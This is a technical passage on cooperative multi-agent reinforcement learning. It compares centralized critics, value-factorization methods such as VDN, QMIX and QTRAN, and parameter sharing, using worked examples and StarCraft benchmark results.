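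Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on four small battles in StarCraft, where agents were rewarded at each step for damaging the enemy. They ran each method 35 times, and the table gives average win rates in percent. The local critics saw only what their agent saw, while the global critics also saw the whole map. Both kinds of critic estimated the value of the situation rather than of each action, and neither version used the counterfactual baseline.

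| Battle | Local critic | Global critic | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 47 | 83 | 87 |
| 5 marines | 63 | 67 | 81 |
| 5 wraiths | 18 | 65 | 82 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 27 | 36 | 47 |

These results favor centralized critics, but the critics differed in more than their input. The local critics shared most of their network with the policies, while the global critics had a separate network. Foerster and colleagues credited the improvement to more accurate estimates. They also found that exploration, rather than the size of a centralized critic, was the main obstacle to larger teams.

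### MAPPO and what reaches the agents

MAPPO applies proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard single-agent algorithm, to teams. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, described its steps. The agents play a batch of episodes with their current policies. The critic $\hat V$ estimates the value of each situation from global information but doesn't receive the agents' actions. The algorithm computes the critic's surprise $\delta_t$ at every step and adds up the surprises from that step onward, with less weight on later ones, to get an advantage $A_t$ for the action taken. Each policy then maximizes the average of

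$$\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\right)$$

where $\rho_t$ is the new probability of the action divided by the old one. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a policy gains nothing from making a successful action more than 20% likelier in one round of updates. This also limits how much an agent's partners can change at once.

The critic's performance depends heavily on its input. When Yu and colleagues joined all the agents' observations, the critic did badly on StarCraft maps with many units. The benchmark's global state, which omits details such as which actions an agent has available, gave poorer results on hard maps. Combining global and agent-specific information worked best. The table compares these three critics with the critic used by independent PPO (IPPO).

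| Method | What the critic receives | What reaches an agent's policy |
|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | All observations and actions | The slope of the estimate as the agent varies its own action |
| COMA | Global state, the agent's observation, the partners' actions | The value of the agent's action compared with its other actions |
| MAPPO | Global state, usually with the agent's observation | How much better things went than the critic predicted |
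| IPPO | The agent's own observation | The same comparison, based on a local prediction |

In every case, the critic changes the policy only through an average over many sampled situations.

### Why the expected gradient stays the same

Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, showed what this averaging does. A perfect local critic gives the average value of an agent's action over everything its partners may have seen and may do. A perfect centralized critic gives a separate value for each of these cases. But the agent's policy can't distinguish the cases, so its updates average over them anyway. Writing $\mathbf{h}$ for all the agents' histories,

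$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\, Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\; \mathbb{E}\left[Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) \mid h_i, a_i\right]\right]$$

The inner average on the right is exactly the local critic's value $Q_i(h_i,a_i)$, so both critics give the same expected gradient.

The button game confirms this. Let the gradient toward pressing be the rate at which the team's expected reward changes as one agent presses more often. With a local critic and a partner that presses 5% of the time, it is $Q(\text{press}) - Q(\text{wait}) = -4.25 - 0.70 = -4.95$. A centralized critic supplies the four joint values instead, and the updates average them:

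$$\left[0.05 \times 10 + 0.95 \times (-5)\right] - \left[0.05 \times (-5) + 0.95 \times 1\right] = -4.95$$

The critic's table contains the reward of 10, yet the agents still learn to wait. Because this game lasts only one step, a perfect centralized critic returns the reward that the team has already received. It doesn't solve the noise problem in large teams either, because it assigns zero to attempts that earned zero. COMA's baseline also leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because it doesn't depend on the agent's own action.

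Lyu and colleagues also ran the climbing game 50 times with each kind of critic. With both critics, the agents settled on the safe joint action worth 5, while a central controller always found the one worth 11. In a task called Move Box, two agents have to push a heavy box together, either to a nearby target worth 10 or to a distant one worth 100. The agents chose the nearby target with either critic.

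The theorem assumes that the critics have converged to the true values for the current policies, that agents remember a fixed number of past steps, and that policies have the same form under both critics. The first assumption is the least realistic, as Lyu and colleagues acknowledge, because the policies keep changing while the critics learn.

MADDPG falls outside the theorem because its updates are off-policy. They average over partner actions from the replay buffer, which were chosen by earlier policies. If the same averaging is applied to the two-agent button game, the gradient toward pressing is $21p - 6$, where $p$ is how often the partner presses in the data. If half of the buffer comes from when the partner pressed 50% of the time and half from when it pressed 5% of the time, $p$ is 27.5% and the gradient is only −0.23. Old data can therefore weaken or even reverse the push toward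 waiting, depending on what the partner did earlier. The critic's ability to identify the best joint action still plays no part, which is consistent with MADDPG's failure in the continuous game with two peaks.

### More variance, but an easier target

Lyu and colleagues also proved that a perfect centralized critic gives a policy gradient at least as noisy as a perfect local critic does, and often noisier, because the local critic has already averaged over the partners' behavior, while the centralized critic leaves this averaging to the policy updates. In the button game, when agents press 5% of the time, the variance of a single-attempt gradient is 337 with a local critic and 553 with a centralized one. COMA's baseline raises it to 796 because it moves the rare values for pressing further from zero. When agents press half the time, the same baseline reduces the variance from 131 to 110.

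A centralized critic is easier to train, however. A local critic has to learn from rewards that vary with the partners' unseen actions, and the values it should predict change whenever the partners' policies change. The choice is therefore between the noisier policy updates of a centralized critic and the less accurate estimates of a local one, and we can't tell from theory alone which matters more.

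In the 2021 experiments, most with 20 runs per method, the two critics did about equally well on most tasks, including StarCraft. Where they differed, the local critic was usually more reliable. In one such task, two agents choose between a door hiding treasure and a door hiding a tiger. They can listen for noisy clues, and they earn the most by opening the right door together. Teams with a centralized critic learned to open an agreed door immediately, without listening. In another task, two agents must catch a moving target at the same moment, and the centralized critic fell behind the local one as the grid grew from 4 by 4 to 12 by 12.

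These tests gave both critics the agents' histories. Many popular methods instead give the centralized critic the true state. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a critic with only the state can push policies in a wrong direction on average. In the tiger task, for example, listening doesn't move the treasure, so a critic that sees only the state gives the same estimate before and after. It treats listening as wasted time, although the agents now know more. Lyu and colleagues recommend giving the critic both the state and the histories. They found no significant gap between the kinds of critic on most of the common benchmarks they tried, partly because little is hidden from the agents in those benchmarks.

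### Independent PPO against MAPPO

The best-known comparison on StarCraft began with *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (2020). Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues trained IPPO on 16 maps and compared its results on five of them with published figures for an early version of MAPPO. On the corridor map, IPPO won 80% of battles and MAPPO won none. When they replaced IPPO's local critics with critics that saw the full state, performance fell substantially on a selection of hard maps.

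Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison on 23 maps with six runs per method, using their improved critic inputs and normalized value estimates. The large gaps disappeared. The table shows median win rates in percent on three hard maps after at most ten million steps.

| Map | IPPO, 2020 | MAPPO, 2020 | IPPO, 2021 | MAPPO, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 80 | 0 | 98 | 100 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 60 | 9 | 84 | 88 |
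| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 90 | 80 | 83 | 84 |

MAPPO's improvement on corridor, from 0 to 100%, is far larger than any difference between MAPPO and IPPO in the later study. The largest difference in that study was on a map with 27 units against 30, where MAPPO won 94% of games and IPPO won 70%. The two methods were nearly equal on most maps, and Ellis and colleagues later found the same on SMACv2. In both studies, even the IPPO agents shared network weights.

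Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that clipping the policy updates was essential to IPPO's success, and that lowering the learning rate without clipping did not have the same effect. They suggested that clipping protects agents from sudden changes in their partners' behavior. They also concluded that these maps don't contain the trap of the climbing game, perhaps because units can solve a hard coordination problem as a series of easier ones. IPPO's high win rates therefore aren't evidence that it would escape the trap in other tasks.

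In Yu and colleagues' study, the strongest evidence for a centralized critic comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own and have to interpret one another's hints. MAPPO's critic could see the hidden cards. With two players, MAPPO averaged 23.89 and IPPO 24.00. The difference grew with the number of players, and with five, MAPPO scored 23.04 and IPPO 20.75. Yu and colleagues concluded that a centralized critic can be crucial.

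This result goes against Lyu and colleagues' expectation that larger teams would make a centralized critic's disadvantages worse. It is still compatible with their theorem because the local critic in Hanabi has to average over unseen cards and several partners' habits, and it may never learn to do this accurately in a finite training run. Some settings had only three runs, so the exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain. A centralized critic seems most useful when important information is hidden and a local critic learns poorly. There is little sign that it leads agents to a joint strategy that their own exploration makes unattractive.

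### Assuming that partners will cooperate

A centralized critic can change which joint strategy the agents reach if the algorithm uses its values differently. Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht (2022), in *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the average over partners' likely actions with the assumption that partners will do whatever is best:

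$$a_{-i}^{+} = \arg\max_{a_{-i}} Q(s, a_i, a_{-i})$$

The algorithm, Pareto-AC, then updates agent $i$ as if its partners had chosen $a_{-i}^{+}$. Under this assumption, pressing in the button game is worth 10 and waiting is worth 1, so the gradient toward pressing is +9 no matter how rarely the partners press.

This resembles the optimistic rules for independent learners, but random rewards are less of a problem. Pareto-AC's critic averages the random rewards for each joint action, and the algorithm takes the maximum only over the partners' actions. In the version of the button game where joint waiting occasionally gives a reward of 12, an accurate critic still values it at 1.

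Christianos and colleagues report that Pareto-AC found a best equilibrium in all 21 distinct two-by-two games in which the players agree on the best outcome, and in three larger games from Claus and Boutilier. It was also the only one of eight algorithms to solve all three of their more complex tasks. But it needs a lot of computation for large teams because they have so many joint actions. A version that needs less computation, which approximates the team's value with a graph of smaller terms, came second.

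Pareto-AC's assumption also has to turn out to be true. It suits agents that want the same outcome and all train this way, but an agent that presses alongside an ordinary learner will keep losing 5. The critic still has to learn that a joint press is worth 10, and Pareto-AC doesn't make the first joint press any more likely.

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient*, proposed a simpler change: setting negative advantages to zero. Agents then learn only from outcomes that were better than expected. The method did better than strong alternatives on 13 of 19 tasks, which included simulated robots and a cooking game, and equally well on the rest. Zhao and colleagues also proved that an optimal policy remains a stable point of the method.

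In the two-agent button game, suppose the advantage is the reward minus the team's true average reward, and negative advantages are clipped to zero. When each agent presses with probability $p = 0.05$, the average reward is 0.45, so a joint press has an advantage of 9.55 and a joint wait 0.55, while a lone press has a negative advantage and is clipped. Clipping raises the gradient toward pressing from −4.95 to −0.04. Agents now learn to press if their initial probability of pressing is above 7.1%, compared with 28.6% without clipping. The clipping must happen before averaging over the other agent's actions. A perfect local critic of individual actions averages first and gives pressing an advantage of −4.70, and clipping that to zero would discard the rare successes along with the failures.

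### Updating one agent at a time

*Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduced HAPPO to address a different problem, which is that agents' simultaneous updates can conflict. Suppose two robots at a doorway earn a reward only if exactly one goes through, and both currently tend to wait. Each would do better by going while the other waits, so if both make a large update at the same time, they collide. Their separate gradients add up to the joint gradient, but this protects the team only when the steps are small.

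HAPPO updates the agents one after another in a random order. After the first agent makes a clipped PPO update, the algorithm reweights the recorded episodes to reflect that agent's new policy, then updates the second agent. For example, if the first agent has cut its probability of pressing from 5% to 4%, attempts in which it pressed count 0.8 times as much in the second agent's update. The agents don't need to share weights.

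The method relies on splitting the team's advantage into one contribution per agent, each measured given the choices of the agents before it. For a joint press at $p = 0.05$, the first agent's press contributes −4.70 and the second agent's contributes +14.25, which add up to the joint advantage of 9.55. The 2021 work used this split to derive a guarantee that the team's expected return does not fall from one round of updates to the next. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later showed that HAPPO's clipped objective also fits a more general framework with its own theoretical guarantees.

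A team that improves steadily can still end up with all its agents waiting. If the team starts below the threshold, every small step toward the larger reward would at first lower its return.

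## Which joint strategies can value factorization find?

A centralized critic can value a joint press at 10 and still leave the agents waiting, because its estimates affect their policies only as averages. Value factorization removes the separate policies. The algorithm learns one estimate of the team's value, built from one function per agent, and each agent chooses the action that its own function scores highest. Anything the team learns about coordination must therefore be represented by functions that each take only one agent's history and action as input.

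### The individual-global-max condition

This only works if the agents' separate choices add up to the choice that the team's value function would make. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, named this requirement individual-global-max:

$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{a}} Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) = \left(\arg\max_{a_1} Q_1(h_1,a_1),\; \dots,\; \arg\max_{a_n} Q_n(h_n,a_n)\right)$$

Here $Q_{tot}$ is the learned value of a joint action and $Q_i$ is agent $i$'s own function. The condition also reduces the computation required for learning. Q-learning uses the value of the best joint action at every step, and the algorithm can find that value by maximizing each agent's function separately instead of comparing all joint actions.

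The condition can hold even when $Q_{tot}$ is wrong. In the button game, agents that all wait satisfy it if the learned team value also peaks at waiting. *Greedy-based Value Representation for Optimal Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2022) therefore adds a second requirement, true-global-max, under which the learned team value must peak at the truly best joint action.

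The button game can meet both requirements. If each agent's function gives 1 to pressing and 0 to waiting, everyone presses. Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Weighted QMIX* that agents can represent any deterministic joint policy this way if they see the full state. So when value factorization misses such a policy in a fully observed game, the right functions exist but learning did not select them.

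### VDN adds the agents' values

The simplest factorization is a sum. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, introduced VDN, which assumes that

$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(h_i,a_i)$$

No term depends on another agent's action, so the sum is largest when every agent maximizes its own term. During training, the algorithm compares the sum with the team reward plus the discounted value of the next step:

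$$\delta = r + \gamma \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{u} Q_i(h_i',u) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(h_i,a_i)$$

It then adjusts all the agents' functions to reduce this one error. No agent has a reward of its own, and $Q_i$ does not have to estimate any particular reward.

VDN's sum of per-agent values helps with credit assignment. Suppose two robots each earn the team a reward of 1 by delivering a parcel. An independent learner receives 1 or 2 for the same delivery, depending on whether its partner, out of sight, also delivered one. In VDN, the partner's term can account for the partner's parcel, so the robot's own term only has to account for the 1 from its own delivery.

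Sunehag and colleagues also wanted to avoid what they call the lazy agent problem. When they trained a central controller for two agents, sometimes only one learned anything useful. The second agent's exploration got in the first agent's way and lowered the team reward, so the controller learned to keep the second agent idle. In their two-player maze tasks, value decomposition did much better than either central control or independent learning.

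### QMIX mixes them through non-negative weights

A sum is more restrictive than it needs to be. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, observed that the agents' choices still agree with the team's as long as raising one agent's value never lowers the team's value:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i$$

This is enough because, from any joint action, switching the agents one at a time to the action each values most never lowers $Q_{tot}$. The joint action in which every agent takes its most valued action is therefore at least as good as any other.

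QMIX enforces this through a small mixing network. If $\mathbf{q}$ is the list of values $Q_1,\dots,Q_n$ for the chosen actions, the network computes

$$\mathbf{z} = \operatorname{ELU}\left(|W_1(s)|\,\mathbf{q} + \mathbf{b}_1(s)\right), \qquad Q_{tot} = |\mathbf{w}_2(s)|^{\top}\mathbf{z} + b_2(s)$$

Separate networks, called hypernetworks, compute the weights $W_1$ and $\mathbf{w}_2$ from the global state $s$, and the algorithm takes the absolute value of each weight. With five agents and the 32 hidden units that Rashid and colleagues used, the hypernetworks produce 160 weights for the first layer and 32 for the second. Because the resulting weights are never negative and ELU always increases with its input, raising any input to the mixing network never lowers its output. Some code replaces the absolute value with softplus, a smooth function that is always positive, because the absolute value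 has a kink at zero, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes.

The biases $\mathbf{b}_1$ and $b_2$ also come from the state and may be negative, so the state can raise or lower the team's value in any way. If the state entered the mixing network alongside the agents' values, the non-negative weights would force the team's value to rise with every feature of the state. After training, the developer can discard the mixing network and the hypernetworks, because each agent needs only its own $Q_i$.

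QMIX can exactly represent a team value if each agent ranks its own actions in the same order whatever the others do, but not if an agent's best action depends on what its partners are doing at the same moment. Hidden information limits QMIX further, because an agent that can't tell two states apart has to rank its actions the same way in both.

### The two-step game

Rashid and colleagues built a small game to show what the mixing network adds. Agent 1 first chooses which of two games the pair will play. In the first game, the reward is always 7. In the second, it is 8 if both agents play B, 1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. The agents acted at random throughout training, so every outcome appeared equally often and any difference between the two methods could come only from the form of the value function. The table shows what each method learned about the second game.

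| | A, A | A, B | B, A | B, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| VDN | −1.87 | 2.31 | 2.33 | 6.51 |
| QMIX | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 8.00 |

Both methods rank B, B first in the second game, so both would play it correctly. But VDN values that outcome at 6.51 instead of 8, so agent 1 chooses the safe game and the team earns 7. QMIX values the second game correctly, so agent 1 chooses it and the team earns 8. An error in the value of a later step can thus lead to a worse earlier decision, even if it doesn't change the choice at the later step.

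Against a random partner, A averages 0.5 and B averages 4.5, and the average over all four outcomes is 2.5. VDN fits the additive function with the smallest squared error, which gives B, B a value of $4.5 + 4.5 - 2.5 = 6.5$, less than 7. Independent learners also earned 7, as did a version of QMIX without the hidden layer, which can only take a weighted sum. A version that kept the hidden layer but ignored the state earned 8, so QMIX's advantage in this game came from the nonlinear mixing.

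The second game suits QMIX because B is the better action whatever the partner does, whereas pressing a button is better only if the partner presses too.

### The button game under both methods

When two agents act independently, the best additive fit to their rewards is

$$\hat Q(a_1,a_2) = \bar R(a_1) + \bar R(a_2) - \bar R$$

where $\bar R(a_i)$ is the average reward that follows agent $i$'s action and $\bar R$ is the overall average. If the agents press 5% of the time, the averages are −4.25 for pressing and 0.70 for waiting, the same as for an independent learner. VDN may shift both by the same constant, but the difference between them, and therefore the choice, stays the same.

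Finding the best monotonic fit requires comparing the possible rankings of the two actions. If QMIX ranks waiting above pressing for both agents, it can't value a joint press above a lone press, so the fit gives both their weighted average of −4.62. That is far too low for the joint press, but joint presses make up only one attempt in 400. If QMIX ranks pressing first for both agents, it can give the joint press its true value of 10, but it can't value a joint wait above a lone press. The fit gives both of these 0.43, which is wrong for almost every attempt. The mean squared error is 0.55 with waiting first, 3.09 with pressing first, and 1.84 when the two agents' rankings differ, so the best fit ranks waiting first for both agents.

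| Data and type of fit | Both press | One presses | Neither presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 10 | −5 | 1 |
| Pressing 5% of the time, additive | −8.95 | −4.00 | 0.95 |
| Pressing 5% of the time, monotonic | −4.62 | −4.62 | 1.00 |
| Pressing 50% of the time, additive | 4.75 | 0.25 | −4.25 |
| Pressing 50% of the time, monotonic | 10.00 | −3.00 | −3.00 |

With uniform data, both methods choose to press. So the form of the value function doesn't by itself rule out the joint press. It forces the fit to sacrifice accuracy on some joint actions, and the data determine which ones. The additive fit switches from waiting to pressing when the agents press 28.6% of the time, just like an independent learner. The best monotonic fit switches at 19.5%. QMIX's extra flexibility therefore makes the trap smaller but doesn't remove it. (These figures assume that training finds the best fit of each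 kind, which a neural network may not do.)

Most Q-learning agents explore by choosing a random action with probability $\varepsilon$ and their preferred action otherwise. Two agents that prefer waiting therefore each press in $\varepsilon/2$ of attempts, and they keep preferring to wait unless $\varepsilon$ is above 57% with VDN or 39% with QMIX. In the StarCraft experiments, Rashid and colleagues started $\varepsilon$ at 100% and lowered it to 5% over the first 50,000 steps. On that schedule, two agents have a good chance of learning to press together, because the early data are close to uniform, and once both agents prefer pressing, most new data are joint presses. With five agents, VDN needs $\varepsilon$ above 89%, so $\varepsilon$ is too low for most of the schedule.

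The strategy VDN finds also depends on the replay buffer. In the mixed buffer from the MADDPG example, both agents press 50% of the time in half of the data and 5% in the other half. MADDPG's gradient still pointed slightly toward waiting, but an additive fit gives a joint press a value of 2.80 and a joint wait −0.58, so VDN would choose to press. The two agents' presses coincide more often in this buffer than their overall frequency suggests, because both agents were exploring in the same period.

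More exploration doesn't always lead a team to the best joint action. Wan and colleagues worked out which joint actions are stable for a VDN team with a given $\varepsilon$, meaning that the team can keep preferring them once it has adopted them. In one of their test games, about 35% of runs with $\varepsilon = 0.4$ ended at the best joint action and 65% at an inferior one. With $\varepsilon$ above 0.857, only one stable outcome remained, but in games with relative overgeneralization the remaining outcome can be the inferior one.

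Wan and colleagues state that monotonic methods obey the same formula as additive ones, but this can't be true of QMIX in general. For the second game in the two-step experiment, the formula gives the joint action (A, A) a value of −1.5, whereas QMIX learned the correct value of 0.

### The QTRAN payoff table

The best-known published example of the limit comes from Son and colleagues. Two agents have three actions each and receive these rewards:

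| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **B** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **C** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

The agents should both play A. After 20,000 steps of purely random exploration, VDN valued this joint action at −5.42 and QMIX valued it at −8.08. Both methods gave higher values to combinations of B and C, which earn nothing. Son and colleagues' method, QTRAN, valued both agents playing A at 8.00 and selected it.

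In *Weighted QMIX*, Rashid and colleagues used the same table to argue that the best monotonic fit to evenly weighted data can favor the wrong joint action. The argument is right in general, but this table is not an example of it. The function that QMIX learned is close to −8 wherever either agent plays A and 0 elsewhere, and its squared errors add up to 320. A monotonic function that gives 8 to joint A and −6 to everything else has a total of 288, and it would make both agents play A. So in Son and colleagues' experiment, QMIX's training must have stopped at a fit that was not the best available. If the reward for joint A were 6 instead of 8, the first total would fall to 259 while the second stayed at 288, and the best fit would favor B and C.

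### Building the value from pairs and triples

The parts of a factorization can be groups of agents as well as single agents. In *The Representational Capacity of Action-Value Networks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues tested values built from single agents, pairs and triples in one-step games, most with six agents. They trained each network on 100,000 joint actions chosen uniformly at random, repeated this ten times, and compared the learned values with the true ones.

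Castellini and colleagues' version of the climbing game pays 6 if all six agents play the first action, nothing if only some do, and 3 if none does. VDN ranked the inferior outcomes correctly but not the best one. A sum over all 15 pairs of agents got the best outcome right. A sum over all 20 triples gave that outcome a large negative value, even though it can represent everything that the pairs can. Castellini and colleagues suspect that a large error on this joint action allowed smaller errors on many others. A single network with a separate output for each of the 729 joint actions also failed to learn the right values in the time available.

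No factorization solved a game in which the team earns 6 only if exactly one agent sends a telegram. When an agent's partners act at random, it earns 0.94 on average by staying idle and 0.19 by sending, so all the factorizations overvalued the outcome in which nobody sends, which earns nothing. In a game that rewards agents for splitting evenly between two actions, sums over all pairs or all triples of agents ranked the outcomes almost perfectly, but dividing the agents into separate random pairs was not enough to rank them that well.

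Since the data were uniform, poor exploration can't explain these failures. Larger parts also make it harder for the agents to choose actions. A pair's value depends on both agents' actions, so agents can no longer choose separately and must exchange messages or use a central procedure to find the best combination.

### QTRAN allows overestimates

QTRAN keeps VDN's sum for choosing actions but no longer requires it to equal the team's value. A second network learns the joint value $Q_{jt}$ without any restriction on its form. Training then pushes the sum to satisfy two conditions:

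$$\sum_{i} Q_i(h_i,a_i) - Q_{jt}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) + V(\mathbf{h}) \;\begin{cases} = 0 & \text{for the agents' preferred joint action} \\ \ge 0 & \text{for every other joint action} \end{cases}$$

The term $V$ corrects for what individual agents can't observe, and is zero if they see everything. In the button game, values of 5 for pressing and 1 for waiting satisfy both conditions. They add up to 10 when both agents press, which is exact. They add up to 6 when only one presses and 2 when both wait. These sums are overestimates, which the conditions allow for these outcomes.

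Agents that prefer waiting can't satisfy both conditions. The first would set the value of waiting to 0.5. Pressing would have to score less than that, so two presses would add up to less than 1, but the second condition requires at least 10. QTRAN penalizes this violation only when a joint press appears in the data, which may be rare. But lone presses don't push the value of pressing back down, because their sum can exceed −5 by any amount.

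This reasoning assumes that the conditions hold exactly. Checking them for every joint action would take far too much computation, so QTRAN only penalizes violations in the sampled data. Son and colleagues tested it on a hunting task in which predators earn 1 when at least two of them catch a prey and lose up to 1.5 when one catches it alone. With four predators and the larger penalties, VDN and QMIX learned to run away from the prey. At the largest penalty, the basic version of QTRAN never earned a positive reward either. A variant with a stricter second condition was still improving after ten million steps.

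### Weighted QMIX counts good outcomes more

Weighted QMIX changes how much each error counts. It keeps the monotonic mixing network for choosing actions and adds a second, unrestricted network to estimate the true value of joint actions. In the simplest form, errors on the best joint action get a weight of 1 and all others get a smaller weight $\alpha$. Rashid and colleagues proved that for any table of values, a small enough $\alpha$ ensures that the monotonic fit assigns the highest value to the best joint action. Identifying that action exactly takes too much computation for large teams, so their practical versions give full weight to outcomes that look better than the current choice or that the monotonic network underestimates.

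In the two-agent button game, if agents press 5% of the time, setting $\alpha = 0.1$ switches the best monotonic fit from waiting to pressing. If they press only 1% of the time, the best fit at the same $\alpha$ is waiting. The right weight therefore depends on how rare joint success is, which a developer doesn't know when choosing the weight.

Rashid and colleagues tested several methods on a hunting task with eight agents and a penalty of 2 for a lone capture attempt. QMIX and MADDPG never learned a policy with a positive return. Both versions of Weighted QMIX solved the task faster than QTRAN did. When Wan and colleagues later raised the penalty, Weighted QMIX with $\alpha = 0.1$ also failed.

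### QPLEX removes the restriction

QPLEX, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2020, splits each agent's function into the value of the situation and the advantage of each action, and combines the agents' advantages in a mixing network. Wan and colleagues say it can, in theory, represent every team value that satisfies the individual-global-max condition.

Even so, it failed on the hunting tasks of both Rashid and colleagues and Wan and colleagues. This may be partly because of the condition itself. While the agents' own functions rank waiting highest, the team's value must also be highest for waiting. The network can represent the right values, but it can't assign a higher value to a joint press until the agents' rankings change. Wan and colleagues also argue that the number of joint actions makes a complete value function impractical to learn. In their one-step games with three agents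 and six actions, and with four agents and twelve actions, the errors of QTRAN, QPLEX and Weighted QMIX did not shrink during training.

### Greedy-based value representation ignores how bad a failure was

Wan and colleagues' own method, greedy-based value representation, is based on the idea that agents don't need accurate values for bad joint actions. If a joint action is worse than the team's current choice, the method sets its target value slightly below that of the current choice. For example, if two agents currently wait and earn 1, a lone press might count as 0.9 instead of −5. With an additive fit, the agents then switch to pressing if they already press more than 1.1% of the time, compared with 28.6% before.

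For five agents, the threshold falls only from 44% to 24%, because a joint press is much rarer. The method therefore also keeps a separate buffer of episodes that did better than the current choice and replays them often. One joint press in this buffer can influence many updates, but the agents still have to reach the first one by chance.

The method trains several critics to estimate the return of the current choice, and counts an episode as better if its return exceeds their average estimate by three times the spread of their estimates. This margin accounts for disagreement among the critics but not for randomness in the rewards. If a team had already learned to press and joint waiting occasionally gave a reward of 12, the lucky episode could enter the buffer as an improvement, much as random rewards mislead optimistic independent learners.

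In tests with five training runs per setting, this was the only method that found the best joint action in all the one-step games tested, and the only one that solved the hunting task at every penalty. Wan and colleagues also found that their safeguard against misjudged improvements reduced performance on some difficult StarCraft maps.

### Does the limit matter on StarCraft?

QMIX became the standard method because of StarCraft, where its restriction seems to do little harm. In the first experiments, with 20 runs per method, independent Q-learners never learned to win consistently. VDN did better, and QMIX was best or tied for best on every map. Its lead was largest on maps with different types of unit, where it learned to put sturdy units in front of vulnerable ones. On two of these maps, VDN could not match a simple script that attacks the nearest enemy.

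Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended the comparison to the 14 scenarios of SMAC, where QMIX had the highest win rate overall. They tried QTRAN on three scenarios and dropped it after it barely beat independent learners on the easier ones. QTRAN has the stronger theoretical guarantee but did worse on this more complex task, and they attributed this to the difficulty of training with its penalties.

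Weighted QMIX had mixed results. It was much less sensitive than QMIX to the amount of exploration. On a map with 24 agents, QMIX failed when $\varepsilon$ fell over a million steps instead of 50,000, while Weighted QMIX succeeded with both schedules. On the difficult map 6h_vs_8z, only Weighted QMIX with the longer schedule learned a good policy. But on the corridor map it did worse than QMIX until Rashid and colleagues redesigned its additional network, so the network that removes the theoretical limit can also cause failure.

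Wan and colleagues report that QTRAN, QPLEX and Weighted QMIX did no better than QMIX on their SMAC maps. They suggest that SMAC's rewards rarely punish failed coordination, so a monotonic function approximates the joint value well enough. This agrees with the earlier finding that independent PPO does well on SMAC.

In *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu and colleagues (2021) found that QMIX matched its successors on SMAC once its implementation was tuned as carefully as theirs. Many of the gains attributed to richer value functions may therefore have come from better tuning. This makes SMAC a poor place to look for the benefits of removing the monotonicity constraint. It doesn't contradict the hunting results, where the constraint hurts performance because agents are penalized for acting alone.

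*Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) removes the restriction by letting the mixing weights be negative, while keeping QMIX's agents, mixing network and hypernetworks. The network can then fit the whole button table exactly, including the 10 for a joint press. However, the architecture no longer guarantees that the agents will choose the joint action with the highest team value. The mixing network could value a joint press at 10 while each agent's own function still ranks waiting first, because a negative weight can turn a low individual value into a high team value. Training would then have to align the agents' choices with the team's value.

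## What follows when all agents share one set of weights?

Most of the StarCraft teams in the previous sections used parameter sharing, whether researchers trained them with IPPO, MAPPO or QMIX. *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces the idea to a 1993 study by Tan, which predates deep reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues found that sharing made learning more efficient, so they shared policy and critic weights among agents with the same kinds of observations and actions.

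Gupta, Egorov and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out the procedure for policy gradients. Every agent acts on its own observations with a copy of one policy. The algorithm then pools the agents' trajectories, estimates the advantage $A$ of each action, and makes a single update to the shared weights $\psi$ that increases

$$L(\psi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi_{\psi}(a \mid h, m)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid h, m)}\, A(h,m,a)\right]$$

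The average covers the steps of all agents, and a limit on each update keeps the policy from changing too much at once. The input $m$ is a label, here the agent's index number, which lets agents behave differently even if they observe the same thing. The label can instead be a role, such as the type of unit, so that only agents with different roles can respond differently to the same observation.

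Gupta and colleagues compared parameter sharing with separate policies and with a central controller. Parameter sharing and separate policies both generally did better than the central controller, and parameter sharing scaled best. On a large grid, 200 pursuers with shared parameters still learned useful behavior when at least 16 of them had to occupy the same cell to catch an evader. In the standard pursuit task, however, a pursuer earned 0.01 for encountering an evader and 5 for a capture, so the agents had help finding the joint reward. In another task, a team of walking robots carried a package, and performance fell as the team grew from 4 to 10. Starting with two robots and gradually adding more gave better results, but this training also used more episodes.

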